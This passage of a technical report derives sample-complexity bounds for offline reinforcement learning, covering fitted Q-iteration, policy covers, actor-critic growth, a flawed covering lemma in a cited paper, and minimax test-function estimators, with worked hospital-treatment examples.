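$$Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,a)\le\big[Q^*(s,a^*)-f_k(s,a^*)\big]+\big[f_k(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\big].$$

The total loss is the discounted sum of these daily losses along the greedy policy's own path. Each bracket averages at most $e_k$, and the discount factors add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Altogether,

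$$\text{policy loss}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\sqrt C\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^kV\Big).$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from errors that build up over the rounds, and the other comes from a policy that can make a mistake every day. With $\gamma=0.9$, the multiplier on $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ is 200.

Munos and Szepesvári use a milder coefficient. Let $c(m)$ be the largest ratio between the density of the states that any sequence of policies reaches after $m$ steps and the density of the states in the data. Their coefficient is the weighted average $(1-\gamma)^2\sum_m m\gamma^{m-1}c(m)$, which can be finite even if $c(m)$ grows without limit. They also compute a simpler upper bound on it for the problem of when to replace a worn product, such as a car. The state is the product's accumulated use, from 0 to 10, and the states in the data are sampled uniformly, with density 0.1.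 The density of the next state never exceeds 0.5, so the coefficient is at most $0.5/0.1 = 5$.

### Fitted value iteration

Munos and Szepesvári's algorithm fits functions of the state alone. It requires a simulator that can draw $M$ next states for each action at each of $N$ sampled states. The target is the largest, over the actions, of the average reward plus discounted next value. With least-squares regression, $J$ rounds and fresh samples in each, their bound on the policy loss is

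$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt C\,b+O(\gamma^JV)+O\Big(\Big[\frac{d\,(\log N+\log(J/\delta))}{N}\Big]^{1/4}+\Big[\frac{\log(NK)+\log(J/\delta)}{M}\Big]^{1/2}\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the pseudo-dimension of the value functions, and $b$ is the inherent Bellman error, the greatest distance from any $\mathcal{T}g$ to the class. The term with $b$ doesn't shrink with more samples. The last term appears because the largest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. For example, if two treatments are both worth 5, the larger of their estimates will average more than 5.

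With the best split between $N$ and $M$, the statistical error falls only as the inverse sixth root of the total number of samples. Munos and Szepesvári remark that using Q-functions could avoid the last term but would replace $d$ with $Kd$. Regression for a Q-function takes the maximum of a known function $g$ at a single recorded next state, so one next state per record is enough.

### One long trajectory

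Antos and colleagues learned without a simulator, from a single sequence of states, actions and rewards generated by a known behaviour policy. They described their result as the first finite-sample guarantee for learning a policy from such data with continuous states and function approximation. Each round of their algorithm, fitted policy iteration, takes the greedy policy for the previous Q-function and estimates that policy's Q-function, using the auxiliary-class method with $f$ and $h$ from the same class.

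The target now contains $f(s',\pi(s'))$, where $\pi$ is greedy for some earlier function $g$. This is much harder to cover than a maximum. Suppose $g$ gives the two actions at $s'$ the values 5.00 and 5.01. Adding 0.02 to the first value changes the maximum by only 0.01, but it also changes the greedy action. If $f$ gives the two actions the values 9 and 1, the target increases by 7.2. So a cover for $g$ in $L_1$ distance is not enough, and the proof has to count the greedy policies.

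Antos and colleagues introduced the VC-crossing dimension of a class $\mathcal{F}$, which is the VC dimension of the collection of sets $\{x:f_1(x)\ge f_2(x)\}$ with $f_1$ and $f_2$ in $\mathcal{F}$. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the values of two actions, the set contains the states where the first action's value is at least as large as the second's. The greedy policy depends only on these comparisons.

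The VC-crossing dimension is at least as large as the pseudo-dimension, and for a vector space of functions both equal the dimension of the space. But Antos and colleagues construct a class of smooth, increasing functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose pseudo-dimension is at most 3 and whose VC-crossing dimension is infinite. The functions come in pairs stacked on top of each other, and the two functions in a pair stay extremely close while repeatedly crossing. The crossings are too small to raise the pseudo-dimension much, but the sets where one function in a pair exceeds the other include every pattern on arbitrarily many points.

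Let each action have its own function from a class $\mathcal{F}$ with pseudo-dimension $d$ and VC-crossing dimension $d_\times$. The capacity term in their theorem is

$$3Kd+K(K-1)d_\times.$$

Covering $f$ and $h$ on the recorded pairs contributes $2Kd$ to the capacity term, and covering $f$ at the next states contributes $Kd$. The rest of the term comes from the greedy policy, which depends on comparisons between all pairs of actions. For the hospital's linear functions, with values between 0 and 10, both dimensions are at most 4, so the capacity term is at most 32. With ten actions, the bound would be 480. The corresponding exponents for fitted Q-iteration are 16 and 80.

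For a trajectory of length $N$, the statistical part of the error is of order $N^{-1/4}$ up to logarithmic factors, the usual rate when Pollard's inequality bounds a squared error. Antos and colleagues thought the slow rate came from the proof rather than the problem. The statistical error depends on the number of rounds only through a logarithm, even though every round uses the same trajectory.

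### Consecutive days

Pollard's inequality assumes independent records. To use it on a trajectory, Antos and colleagues assume that the process is β-mixing, meaning that its dependence on the past fades over time. The coefficient $\beta_m$ measures how much knowing the history up to a given time can change the probability of an event that starts $m$ steps later, taking the maximum over events and then averaging over histories.

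The proof cuts the $N$ days into $2m$ consecutive blocks of length $k$ and works with every other block. The blocks left out separate the ones that remain, so the remaining blocks are almost independent. Replacing them with truly independent blocks changes the probability of a failure by at most about $m\beta_{k+1}$. Pollard's inequality then applies to the blocks as if each were a single record. For functions with absolute value at most $B$,

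$$\Pr\Big(\sup_f|P_Nf-Pf|>\varepsilon\Big)\le16\,\mathbb{E}\big[N_1(\varepsilon/8,\mathcal{F})\big]\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{128B^2}\Big)+2m\beta_{k+1}.$$

The exponent contains the number of blocks instead of the number of days. Suppose $\beta_k=e^{-k}$ and $N=10{,}000$. With blocks of 10 days, there are 500 usable blocks, and the dependence adds only 0.017 to the failure probability. But the data then counts as only 500 independent records, a factor of 20 fewer than $N$. If the dependence fades at a slower, polynomial rate, Antos and colleagues say their error bound would shrink only with the logarithm of $N$.

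Their constants are enormous. With the hospital's linear functions, this exponential mixing, a doctor who chooses treatments by tossing a fair coin, and $\delta=0.05$, their bound on the statistical part of a single round's root-mean-square Bellman error falls to 1 only after about 130 trillion days. The number grows if the doctor rarely gives one of the treatments, because the method weights each record by the inverse of the probability of its action. The bound on $N$ scales with the inverse square of the smallest such probability.

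### The faster rate

Chen and Jiang used Bernstein's inequality to get a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for the policy loss. They assume a finite class, independent records and exact Bellman completeness. After enough rounds of fitted Q-iteration, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{policy loss}\le\frac{2V}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{56\,C\log(|\mathcal{Q}|^2/\delta)}{3n}}.$$

$|\mathcal{Q}|$ is squared because the records are reused. The auxiliary-class method has the same proven rate, with $|\mathcal{Q}||\mathcal{G}|$ inside the logarithm. To lose at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of $V$, either method needs a number of records proportional to $C/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ times the logarithm.

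If completeness fails because some $\mathcal{T}g$ is a root-mean-square distance $b$ from the class, the bound gains a term $2\sqrt C\,b/(1-\gamma)^2$, which more data doesn't reduce. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=4$, a distance of 0.01 adds 4 to the bound on the loss, on a scale that runs to 10.

Duan and colleagues replaced the logarithm of the class size by the Rademacher complexity, which is the expected largest signed average that chaining bounds. They study treatments that last $H$ days, with a separate function class $\mathcal{Q}_h$ and $n$ transitions for each day. For fitted Q-iteration, they bound the squared Bellman error, averaged over the days, by the squared completeness error plus a constant times

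$$\sum_{h=1}^H R_n(\mathcal{Q}_h)+H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(H/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity. No term for the class of maxima appears, because the data for each day is separate from the data that produced the function inside its targets. In their bound for the auxiliary-class method the maxima do contribute a term, which they control with the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal{Q}$ times a factor that grows with the number of actions.

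By chaining, a class of pseudo-dimension $d$ has Rademacher complexity of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The policy loss is at most $2H\sqrt{C}$ times the square root of the squared Bellman error, so this bound again gives a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for the policy loss.

Duan and colleagues recover the faster rate by measuring the complexity of only those functions close to the best one. Their measure, the critical radius, is roughly the squared distance $r$ from the best function at which the Rademacher complexity of the functions within that distance equals $r$. For linear functions of $d$ features, the critical radius is at most $2d/n$, which gives a policy loss of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ even though the class is infinite. If only $s$ of the $d$ features have nonzero weights and the features have a suitable Gaussian distribution, the critical radius is of order $s\log d/n$.

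### From $D_Q$ and $n$ to a policy guarantee

Suppose the class consists of the hospital's linear functions whose values stay between 0 and 10 for all possible readings, and that it is Bellman complete. Suppose also that doctors toss a coin to choose between the two treatments, and that no policy reaches any group of states more than twice as often as the records contain it. Then $C = 2 \times 2 = 4$.

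For this class we can use a cover in the sup norm over all states and actions. Subtracting 5 from every function leaves linear functions bounded by 5, so the volume argument gives a cover with at most $(1+V/\alpha)^{D_Q}$ functions at tolerance $\alpha$. The same cover works for the maxima, because if two functions differ by at most $\alpha$ everywhere, their maxima also differ by at most $\alpha$.

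Apply the Bernstein argument for squared loss to all pairs of centres. Moving $f$ and $g$ to their nearest centres changes the quantity $(f-y)^2-(\mathcal{T}g-y)^2$ by at most $8V\alpha$, where $y$ is the target that $g$ defines. With $\alpha=V/n$, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round,

$$\|f_k-\mathcal{T}f_{k-1}\|^2\le\frac{V^2}{n}\Big[\frac{28}{3}\Big(2D_Q\log(1+n)+\log\frac1\delta\Big)+24\Big].$$

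For $D_Q=8$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right side is 14.3, so the root-mean-square error is at most 3.8. Multiplying by $200\sqrt C=400$ gives a bound of about 1,500 on the policy loss. This bound is vacuous because no policy can lose more than 10.

About 190,000 records would bring the regression error down to 1. A policy loss of 1 requires a regression error of 1/400, so the squared error has to fall by a factor of 160,000, which takes about 60 billion records. The starting point $f_0=0$ adds less than 0.01 after 94 rounds. The bound on policy loss first drops below 10 at about 490 million records.

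The table gives the number of records that guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of $V$, for three discount factors. It also includes the class of all functions on 1,000 states and two actions, which is Bellman complete if those states form a Markov decision process.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Linear class, $D_Q=8$ | Table, $D_Q=2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 million | 23 billion |
| 0.9 | 60 billion | 18 trillion |
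| 0.99 | 830 trillion | 240 quadrillion |

The discount factor affects the requirement more than the size of the class does. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement for the linear class by about 14,000. Replacing the linear class with the tabular class, which has 250 times the pseudo-dimension, multiplies it by about 300.

The slow-rate argument, which combines Pollard's inequality with Haussler's cover of the losses, applies to any Bellman complete class of pseudo-dimension 8, linear or not. For $\gamma=0.9$ and a policy loss of 1, it requires about $5\times10^{19}$ records, roughly 800 million times as many as the Bernstein argument.

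## What does it cost to cover the policies as well?

Fitted Q-iteration needs no separate cover of the policies, because its targets contain a maximum over actions and a cover of $\mathcal{Q}$ also gives a cover of the maxima. Many other offline methods use the data to choose a policy separate from the value function. For example, Zhou searches a class $\Pi$ for the policy with the best cautious estimate, which contains the average of $f(s',\pi)$ over the recorded next states. Because the choice of $\pi$ depends on those same records, the bound has to hold for every $\pi$ the search might choose.

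This matters even if there is only one value function. Let $f$ assign 1 to giving the drug and 0 to withholding it, in every state. Suppose a policy $\pi$ gives the drug only at the 10,000 recorded next states. As with the memorising functions, the average of $f(s',\pi)$ is 1 on the records, but its expectation is 0 when the readings are continuous. On the records, this policy looks exactly as good as treating everyone. The class $\mathcal{Q}$ has one member and pseudo-dimension 0, so the whole error comes from the choice of policy. Fitted Q-iteration would make no such error, because the maximum over actions is 1 in every state.

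### Covering the policy first

Measure the distance between two policies by how much their action probabilities differ on average at the recorded next states:

$$\rho(\pi,\bar\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s_i')-\bar\pi(a\mid s_i')\big|.$$

If $f$ takes values between 0 and $V$, replacing $\pi$ by $\bar\pi$ changes the average of $f(s',\pi)$ by at most $\frac V2\rho(\pi,\bar\pi)$. So we first cover $\Pi$ at tolerance $\varepsilon/V$, with centres in $\Pi$, which adds an error of at most $\varepsilon/2$.

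Now take one centre $\bar\pi$ and let it choose an action at each recorded next state. This gives a distribution on state-action pairs. Haussler's bound holds for every distribution, so $e(D_Q+1)(4eV/\varepsilon)^{D_Q}$ functions are enough to cover $\mathcal{Q}$ under this one at tolerance $\varepsilon/2$. Let $\mathcal{Q}(\cdot,\Pi)$ be the class of all functions $f(\cdot,\pi)$ with $f$ in $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Then

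$$N_1\big(\varepsilon,\mathcal{Q}(\cdot,\Pi)\big)\le N\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{V},\Pi\Big)\cdot e(D_Q+1)\Big(\frac{4eV}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{D_Q}.$$

The second cover depends on $\bar\pi$, so this count is finite only if there are finitely many centres $\bar\pi$.

For the hospital's linear class at a tolerance of 0.5, the logarithm of the second factor is 46.3. The cover for the maximum over two actions has the same bound. Covering a separate policy therefore adds the logarithm of $N(0.05,\Pi)$, which depends on the kind of policy.

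### Continuous doses

Suppose the doctor chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The class of maxima over actions can then have infinite fat-shattering dimension even when $\mathcal{Q}$ has finite pseudo-dimension, as Antos, Munos and Szepesvári (2007) prove in *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*.

Suppose each finite set $S$ of states has its own dose $a_S$, and let $f_S(x,a)$ be 1 if $a=a_S$ and $x$ is in $S$, and 0 otherwise. At most one function is nonzero at any given dose. If a function equals 1 at two points, the points share a dose, so every other function is 0 at both. The class therefore cannot shatter two points, and its pseudo-dimension is 1. But the maximum of $f_S$ over doses is the indicator of $S$, and these indicators include the memorising functions.

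The paper also shows that learning can fail when nothing limits the possible targets. In its example, the target switches between $+1$ and $-1$ like a sine wave, with a random frequency larger than the number of records. No regression method can learn this target, however many records there are. Learning becomes possible if the frequency has a fixed upper limit.

Antos and colleagues therefore replace the maximum by a search over a restricted set $\Pi$ of dosing rules. The distance $\rho$ does not suit such rules, because doses of 0.50 and 0.51 count as entirely different actions. Antos and colleagues instead assume that the value functions are Lipschitz in the dose, so that $|f(x,a)-f(x,a')|\le L|a-a'|$. Changing a rule by 0.01 on average then changes the average value by at most $0.01L$. A dosing rule is a real-valued function of the state, so Haussler's theorem bounds the covering number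 of the rules in terms of their pseudo-dimension $D_\Pi$. If an action has several coordinates, such as the doses of several drugs, the pseudo-dimensions for the coordinates are added together.

Each round of the algorithm involves two value functions, the one being fitted and the previous one inside the target, as well as the dosing rule, so the combined dimension in the paper's theorem is $2D_Q+D_\Pi$. This is at most 20 if the value functions have eight weights and the dose is a linear function of the three readings, clipped to between 0 and 1.

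Restricting the policies to $\Pi$ adds to the error bound the amount by which the best policy in $\Pi$ falls short of the greedy policy, for the worst-case function in $\mathcal{Q}$. A larger $\Pi$ reduces this shortfall but raises $D_\Pi$.

The statistical error also shrinks slowly. For actions with $d_A$ coordinates and a trajectory of length $N$, it is of order $N^{-1/(4(d_A+1))}$, up to logarithms. The regression controls the average error over all doses, but the policy may choose the dose where the error is largest. If a Lipschitz error has height $h$ at one dose, it must also be large at nearby doses, but its average can still be as small as a multiple of $h^{d_A+1}$. Halving the statistical error takes about 256 times as many records with one drug and about 65,000 times as many with three.

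### Finitely many actions

For deterministic policies with two actions, $\rho$ is twice the fraction of patients on whom the policies disagree, so a radius of 0.05 corresponds to a disagreement of 0.025. The hospital's linear treatment rules have VC dimension at most 4, so Haussler's theorem bounds $\log N(0.05,\Pi)$ by 24.1. The total for $f(\cdot,\pi)$ is then 70.4, compared with 46.3 for the maximum.

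*Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) defines the Natarajan dimension, which replaces the VC dimension when there are more than two actions. A class of policies shatters the states $x_1,\dots,x_m$ if we can assign two different actions to each state so that, for every way of picking one of the two at each state, some policy in the class makes exactly those choices. The Natarajan dimension $d_\Pi$ is the size of the largest set of states that the class shatters. With two actions, it equals the VC dimension.

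For example, a rule can choose among no drug, a low dose and a high dose using two lactate thresholds $c_1\le c_2$. It gives the low dose when lactate is above $c_1$ but no higher than $c_2$, and the high dose when lactate is above $c_2$. For two patients with lactate 1 and 3, we assign the pair "none or low" to the first and "low or high" to the second.

| Cutoffs $c_1$, $c_2$ | Patient with lactate 1 | Patient with lactate 3 |
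|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | none | low |
| 2, 2 | none | high |
| 0.5, 4 | low | low |
| 0.5, 2 | low | high |

All four combinations occur, so the dimension is at least 2. These rules never lower the dose as lactate rises, so the larger option for one patient cannot exceed the smaller option for a patient with higher lactate. Three patients would need at least four different treatments, so the dimension is exactly 2.

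Natarajan extended Sauer's lemma to such classes. On $n$ states, policies with $K$ actions produce at most $n^{d_\Pi}K^{2d_\Pi}$ different lists of actions. On 10,000 patients with different lactate levels, the three-treatment rules can produce about 50 million lists, and the lemma's bound is 8.1 billion. The gap is small on the logarithmic scale that matters, 17.7 against 22.8. According to *Policy learning "without" overlap*, finite bounds on the Natarajan dimension are known for linear rules, decision trees, random forests and neural networks.

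Some methods use the policy in a different way, by comparing it with the recorded action. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), each record's action is a random choice among the $K$ actions. A record gets weight $K$ if its action agrees with $\pi$ and weight 0 otherwise, so the weighted average estimates what would happen under $\pi$. The proof has to control the functions $\mathbf{1}[a=\pi(x)]\,v(x')$, where $v$ is a value function of the next state. If the value functions have pseudo-dimension $d_V$ and both dimensions are at least 6, this composite class has pseudo-dimension at most

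$$6(d_\Pi+d_V)\ln\!\big(2eK(d_\Pi+d_V)\big).$$

The proof counts patterns. Suppose the composite class pseudo-shatters $m$ records with thresholds $t_1,\dots,t_m$. If $\pi$ disagrees with the recorded action, the function is 0, and whether 0 exceeds $t_i$ is already settled. If $\pi$ agrees, the function is $v(x_i')$. So the pattern of above and below depends only on the actions that $\pi$ chooses and on whether each $v(x_i')$ exceeds its threshold. Natarajan's lemma and Sauer's lemma then give

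$$2^m\le m^{d_\Pi}K^{2d_\Pi}\Big(\frac{em}{d_V}\Big)^{d_V}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $m$ and the right side only polynomially, which limits $m$. *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* proves the same bound for the functions $f(x,a)\mathbf{1}[a=\pi(x)]$.

The formula is convenient but loose. With the hospital's linear treatment rules and linear functions of the next state, both dimensions are at most 4. Raising them to 6, as the lemma requires, gives a bound of 351. Applying Sauer's lemma to both classes and solving for $m$ directly gives a bound of 37.

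The looseness also affects sample sizes. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and we want to estimate every average Bellman error to within 0.1 with 95% probability. The paper's bound for infinite classes requires about 1.3 billion records, while its bound for a finite class of a million functions requires about 112,000. One reason for the difference is that the finite bound uses Bernstein's inequality and grows in proportion to $K$, while the infinite bound combines Pollard's inequality with Haussler's theorem and grows with $K^2$.

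### Softmax policies

Many algorithms use policies that choose at random, with probabilities

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,a)}}{\sum_be^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,b)}},$$

where $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of $d$ features with length at most 1. A cover of the parameters $\theta$ gives a cover of these policies, because nearby parameters give nearby probabilities.

Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be at distance $\eta\le\frac12$. Then

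$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta'}(a\mid x)}=(\theta-\theta')\cdot\phi(x,a)+\log\frac{\sum_be^{\theta'\cdot\phi(x,b)}}{\sum_be^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,b)}}.$$

The first term is at most $\eta$ in absolute value. Each term of the upper sum is within a factor $e^{\eta}$ of the matching term of the lower sum, so the second logarithm is also at most $\eta$ in absolute value. The two probabilities therefore differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. Adding up the differences over all actions gives

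$$\sum_a|\pi_\theta(a\mid x)-\pi_{\theta'}(a\mid x)|\le e^{2\eta}-1\le2e\eta.$$

Parameters within $\varepsilon/(2e)$ of each other thus give policies within $\varepsilon$ of each other. If the parameter set has diameter $\Delta$, it fits in a ball of radius $\Delta$, and the volume argument gives

$$N(\varepsilon,\Pi)\le\Big(\frac{4e\Delta}{\varepsilon}+1\Big)^d.$$

The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, and the cover works at every state, including unrecorded ones. For a softmax version of the hospital's treatment rules, with four weights and a diameter of 20, $\log N(0.05,\Pi)$ is at most 33.5.

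Published versions differ in the constant. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses a factor of 8 where the derivation above has $2e\approx5.4$. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) and *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) get a smaller factor by moving along the straight line from $\theta'$ to $\theta$. For a small step $u$ along the line, the total change in the probabilities is at most the average distance of $u\cdot\phi(x,a)$ from its mean, which is at most the length of $u$. This reduces the factor to 1 and the hospital's logarithm to 26.7.

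*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) ends its argument with a bound on the log-ratio of action probabilities. The resulting cover is stronger because each policy has a centre that matches its probability for every action up to a small factor. The logarithm of the cover's size still grows like $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

As the weights grow, a softmax policy approaches a deterministic rule. The bound keeps growing with $\log\Delta$ because it uses a cover that holds at every state, and deterministic cutoff rules have no finite cover of that kind. For very large weights, it is better to cover the policies only on the recorded states.

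### Policies that grow with every step

An actor-critic method alternates between a critic, which estimates the value of the current policy, and an actor, which changes the policy to favour actions with high estimated value. A standard update multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta f_t(x,a)}$ and rescales, where $f_t$ is the critic's estimate at step $t$ and $\eta$ is now the step size. Starting from a policy that chooses uniformly at random, after $T$ steps

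$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(x,a)\Big).$$

If every $f_t$ is linear in the same $d$ features, their sum is too, so the policy is a softmax policy with $d$ parameters. These parameters grow at most linearly in $T$, so the logarithm of the cover's size increases by at most about $d\log T$. For $d = 4$ and $T = 100$, the increase is at most about 18.

This no longer works when the critics are neural networks, or linear functions clipped to a range. A sum of such functions usually lies outside the class, so the policy depends on $T$ separate functions. Covering each one gives a product of $T$ covers, whose log size is proportional to $TD_Q$. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves a product bound of this kind. For 100 steps with the hospital's clipped linear critics and the usual step size, the logarithm of $N(0.05,\Pi)$ comes to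 about 5,900, which is too large for 10,000 records.

Ignoring constants and other logarithms, and as a fraction of $V$, the statistical error is $\sqrt{TD_Q/n}$ and the actor's own error after $T$ steps is $\sqrt{\log K/T}$. Their sum is smallest at about $T=\sqrt{n\log K/D_Q}$ steps, where each error is $(D_Q\log K/n)^{1/4}$. For $D_Q=8$, $K=2$ and 10,000 records, that is about 29 steps and a total error of 0.31. With a fixed policy, the error would be 0.03. Halving the total error takes 16 times as many records.

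Splitting the records into $T$ batches would give the same error, $\sqrt{TD_Q/n}$, without any policy cover, because each critic would be fitted to $n/T$ records that had no influence on its policy. In fitted Q-iteration, reusing the records is much better than splitting them, but here reusing them with a product cover has no advantage over splitting.

Several analyses, mostly of online learners, avoid the product by limiting what the actor can do. The algorithm in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* updates the policy only once every $\sqrt{d^3M}$ episodes, which gives about 44 updates for $d = 8$ features and $M = 10^6$ total episodes.

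*Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2023) limits a different source of growth, the bonuses that its critics add for actions the learner has rarely tried. Each bonus has its own matrix of $d^2$ numbers. The policy class allows at most $2d\log M$ different bonuses, so the logarithm of the covering number is of order $d^3$ up to logarithmic factors, however many steps the actor takes.

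Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, project the policy back onto a fixed class after every update. One version of their algorithm collects new trajectories for every policy, so it doesn't have to cover the policies, and it needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ trajectories to reach an error of $\epsilon$. The other version reuses old trajectories and covers the fixed class, which reduces the number to order $\epsilon^{-2}$. But its guarantee also includes the projection error, which more data doesn't remove.

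For offline data, *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* also fixes a parametric class in advance. It covers the critics and the policy parameters together, so the bound holds for whichever pair the algorithm selects.

### Can one cover serve every policy?

In *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, Thanh Nguyen-Tang and Raman Arora propose a way to avoid this growth. They observe that their proof uses the policy $\pi_t$ only through the functions $f(\cdot,\pi_t)$, so it is enough to cover $\mathcal{Q}(\cdot,\Pi)$, where $\Pi$ is now the set of all policies. This set doesn't depend on $T$, so the actor could take any number of steps without increasing the statistical error bound.

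The proposal depends on a lemma that bounds the size of the cover. In the $L_1$ distance, the lemma says

$$\max\Big\{N_1(\varepsilon,\mathcal{Q}),\,N_1\big(\varepsilon,\mathcal{Q}(\cdot,\Pi)\big)\Big\}\le\prod_aN_1\Big(\frac\varepsilon K,\mathcal{Q}(\cdot,a)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{Q}(\cdot,a)$ contains the functions $f(\cdot,a)$ for one fixed action $a$.

We can test this on the single function from the start of this section, with $f(x,1)=1$ for giving the drug and $f(x,2)=0$ for withholding it. Each $\mathcal{Q}(\cdot,a)$ has one member, so the right side is 1. On the left, $f(x,\pi)$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives the drug in state $x$. A policy can choose this probability separately in every state, so the values of $f(\cdot,\pi)$ on $n$ different states can form any vector in $[0,1]^n$.

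One function cannot cover all of these vectors. The vectors within an average distance $\varepsilon$ of a given centre occupy a volume of at most $(2e\varepsilon)^n$, and the whole cube has volume 1, so a cover needs at least $(1/(2e\varepsilon))^n$ centres. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10,000 records, this is $1.84^{10{,}000}$, or more than $10^{2{,}600}$, so the lemma as stated is false.

The proof does establish the bound for any one policy fixed in advance. Given $f$ and $\pi$, it takes a function $f'$ that is close to $f$ for every action and correctly shows that $f'(\cdot,\pi)$ is close to $f(\cdot,\pi)$. One finite set of functions $f'$ works for all policies, but the centre $f'(\cdot,\pi)$ still depends on $\pi$, so each policy has a separate centre. In the test, $f'=f$ and each function $f(\cdot,\pi)$ is its own centre. The part of the lemma about $N_1(\varepsilon,\mathcal{Q})$ is also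 correct. To hold for all policies, the bound needs an additional factor for the size of a cover of the policies.

The main theorem contains the covering number of $\mathcal{Q}(\cdot,\Pi)$, so the mistake affects it too. Write $N$ for this number. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the policy's loss includes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{62\log(6N/\delta)}{n}+61\varepsilon$$

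for the best choice of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/61$, the last term is at least 1. If it is smaller, $\log N$ is at least $2.4n$ and the middle term is about 150. So whenever there are infinitely many states and the class contains a function like the one in the test, the bound exceeds 1 for every $n$ and is vacuous.

A better proof of the lemma could not fix this, because the theorem's proof requires the sample average of $f(\cdot,\pi)$ to be close to its expectation for all policies at once. For the policy that treats only the recorded patients, the two differ by 1 at every sample size. The paper's rate for classes of finite pseudo-dimension and its extension from single decisions to Markov decision processes both use the lemma. The theorem's separate term for the regression error is unaffected because it involves only the values of $f$ at recorded state-action pairs.

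The algorithm may still perform well. In the test, every update raises the probability of giving the drug by the same amount in every state, so the actor never gets near the memorising policy. A correct proof has to count the policies that the actor can reach. For general critics, the only count derived here is the product of $T$ covers, which brings back the dependence on $T$ and the $n^{-1/4}$ rate. Nguyen-Tang and Arora cite that rate as the worst case of the earlier bounds they set out to improve. For linear, unclipped critics, the softmax cover grows only with $\log T$, so something close to their claim is true.

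## What do test functions add, and what is the effective pseudo-dimension?

Fitted Q-iteration and the auxiliary-class method deal with the next-state noise in the squared Bellman error by regression, which requires Bellman completeness or a helper class that contains every target. Another family of methods averages the Bellman errors without squaring them. Each average uses weights $\tau(s,a)$ from a class $\Omega$ of test functions:

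$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\tau(s,a)\,\big(r+\gamma q(s',\pi)-q(s,a)\big)\big].$$

Given $s$ and $a$, the inner bracket has expectation $(\mathcal{T}^\pi q-q)(s,a)$, the Bellman error of $q$ with its sign reversed. The weight doesn't depend on the next state, so one next state per record gives an unbiased estimate.

In the earlier example with one treatment, recovered, deteriorated and critical patients each make up a third of the records, and the constant function 3.33 had a smaller squared loss than the true function. The constant function's bracket averages 0.67 for recovered patients and $-0.33$ for each of the other groups, so its plain average is zero and doesn't expose the error. Weighting the bracket by a test function equal to 3 for recovered patients and 0 for everyone else gives an average of 0.67, which exposes the error. For the true function, the bracket is $+4.5$ or $-4.5$ with equal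 probability for critical patients and 0 for the others, so the weighted average is zero for every test function.

One test function matters more than the others. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$, let $d_\pi$ be the discounted distribution of the state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits, and let $w_\pi=d_\pi/\mu$. The identity from the start of the report becomes

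$$J(\pi)-q(s_0,\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w_\pi(s,a)\,\big(r+\gamma q(s',\pi)-q(s,a)\big)\big].$$

If $w_\pi$ is in $\Omega$ and every weighted average of $q$ is small, then $q$ gives nearly the right value for $\pi$, even if it is badly wrong at particular states.

### Minimax estimation

Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned this identity into an estimator for a fixed policy. For each $q \in \mathcal{Q}$, it finds the test function that makes the weighted average of $q$ largest in absolute value, then picks the $q$ for which this largest value is smallest. The estimate is accurate if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains $Q^\pi$ and the convex hull of $\Omega$ (the set of all weighted averages of its members) contains $w_\pi$. Neither condition involves applying the Bellman operator to other members of $\mathcal{Q}$.

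The convex hull is enough because the average is linear in $\tau$, so its largest absolute value over the hull is the same as over $\Omega$. Covering $\Omega$ can be much easier than covering its hull. Suppose each test function equals 4 when lactate exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise. This class has pseudo-dimension 1, but its convex hull approximates every increasing function of lactate with values between 0 and 4, and those functions have infinite pseudo-dimension. The covering argument only needs a cover of the cutoff functions. Uehara and colleagues also allow linear combinations of test functions, but then the error bound grows with the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

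They also swap the two roles and learn the weights, using value functions as the tests. The right weights satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,\big(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]=(1-\gamma)f(s_0,\pi)$$

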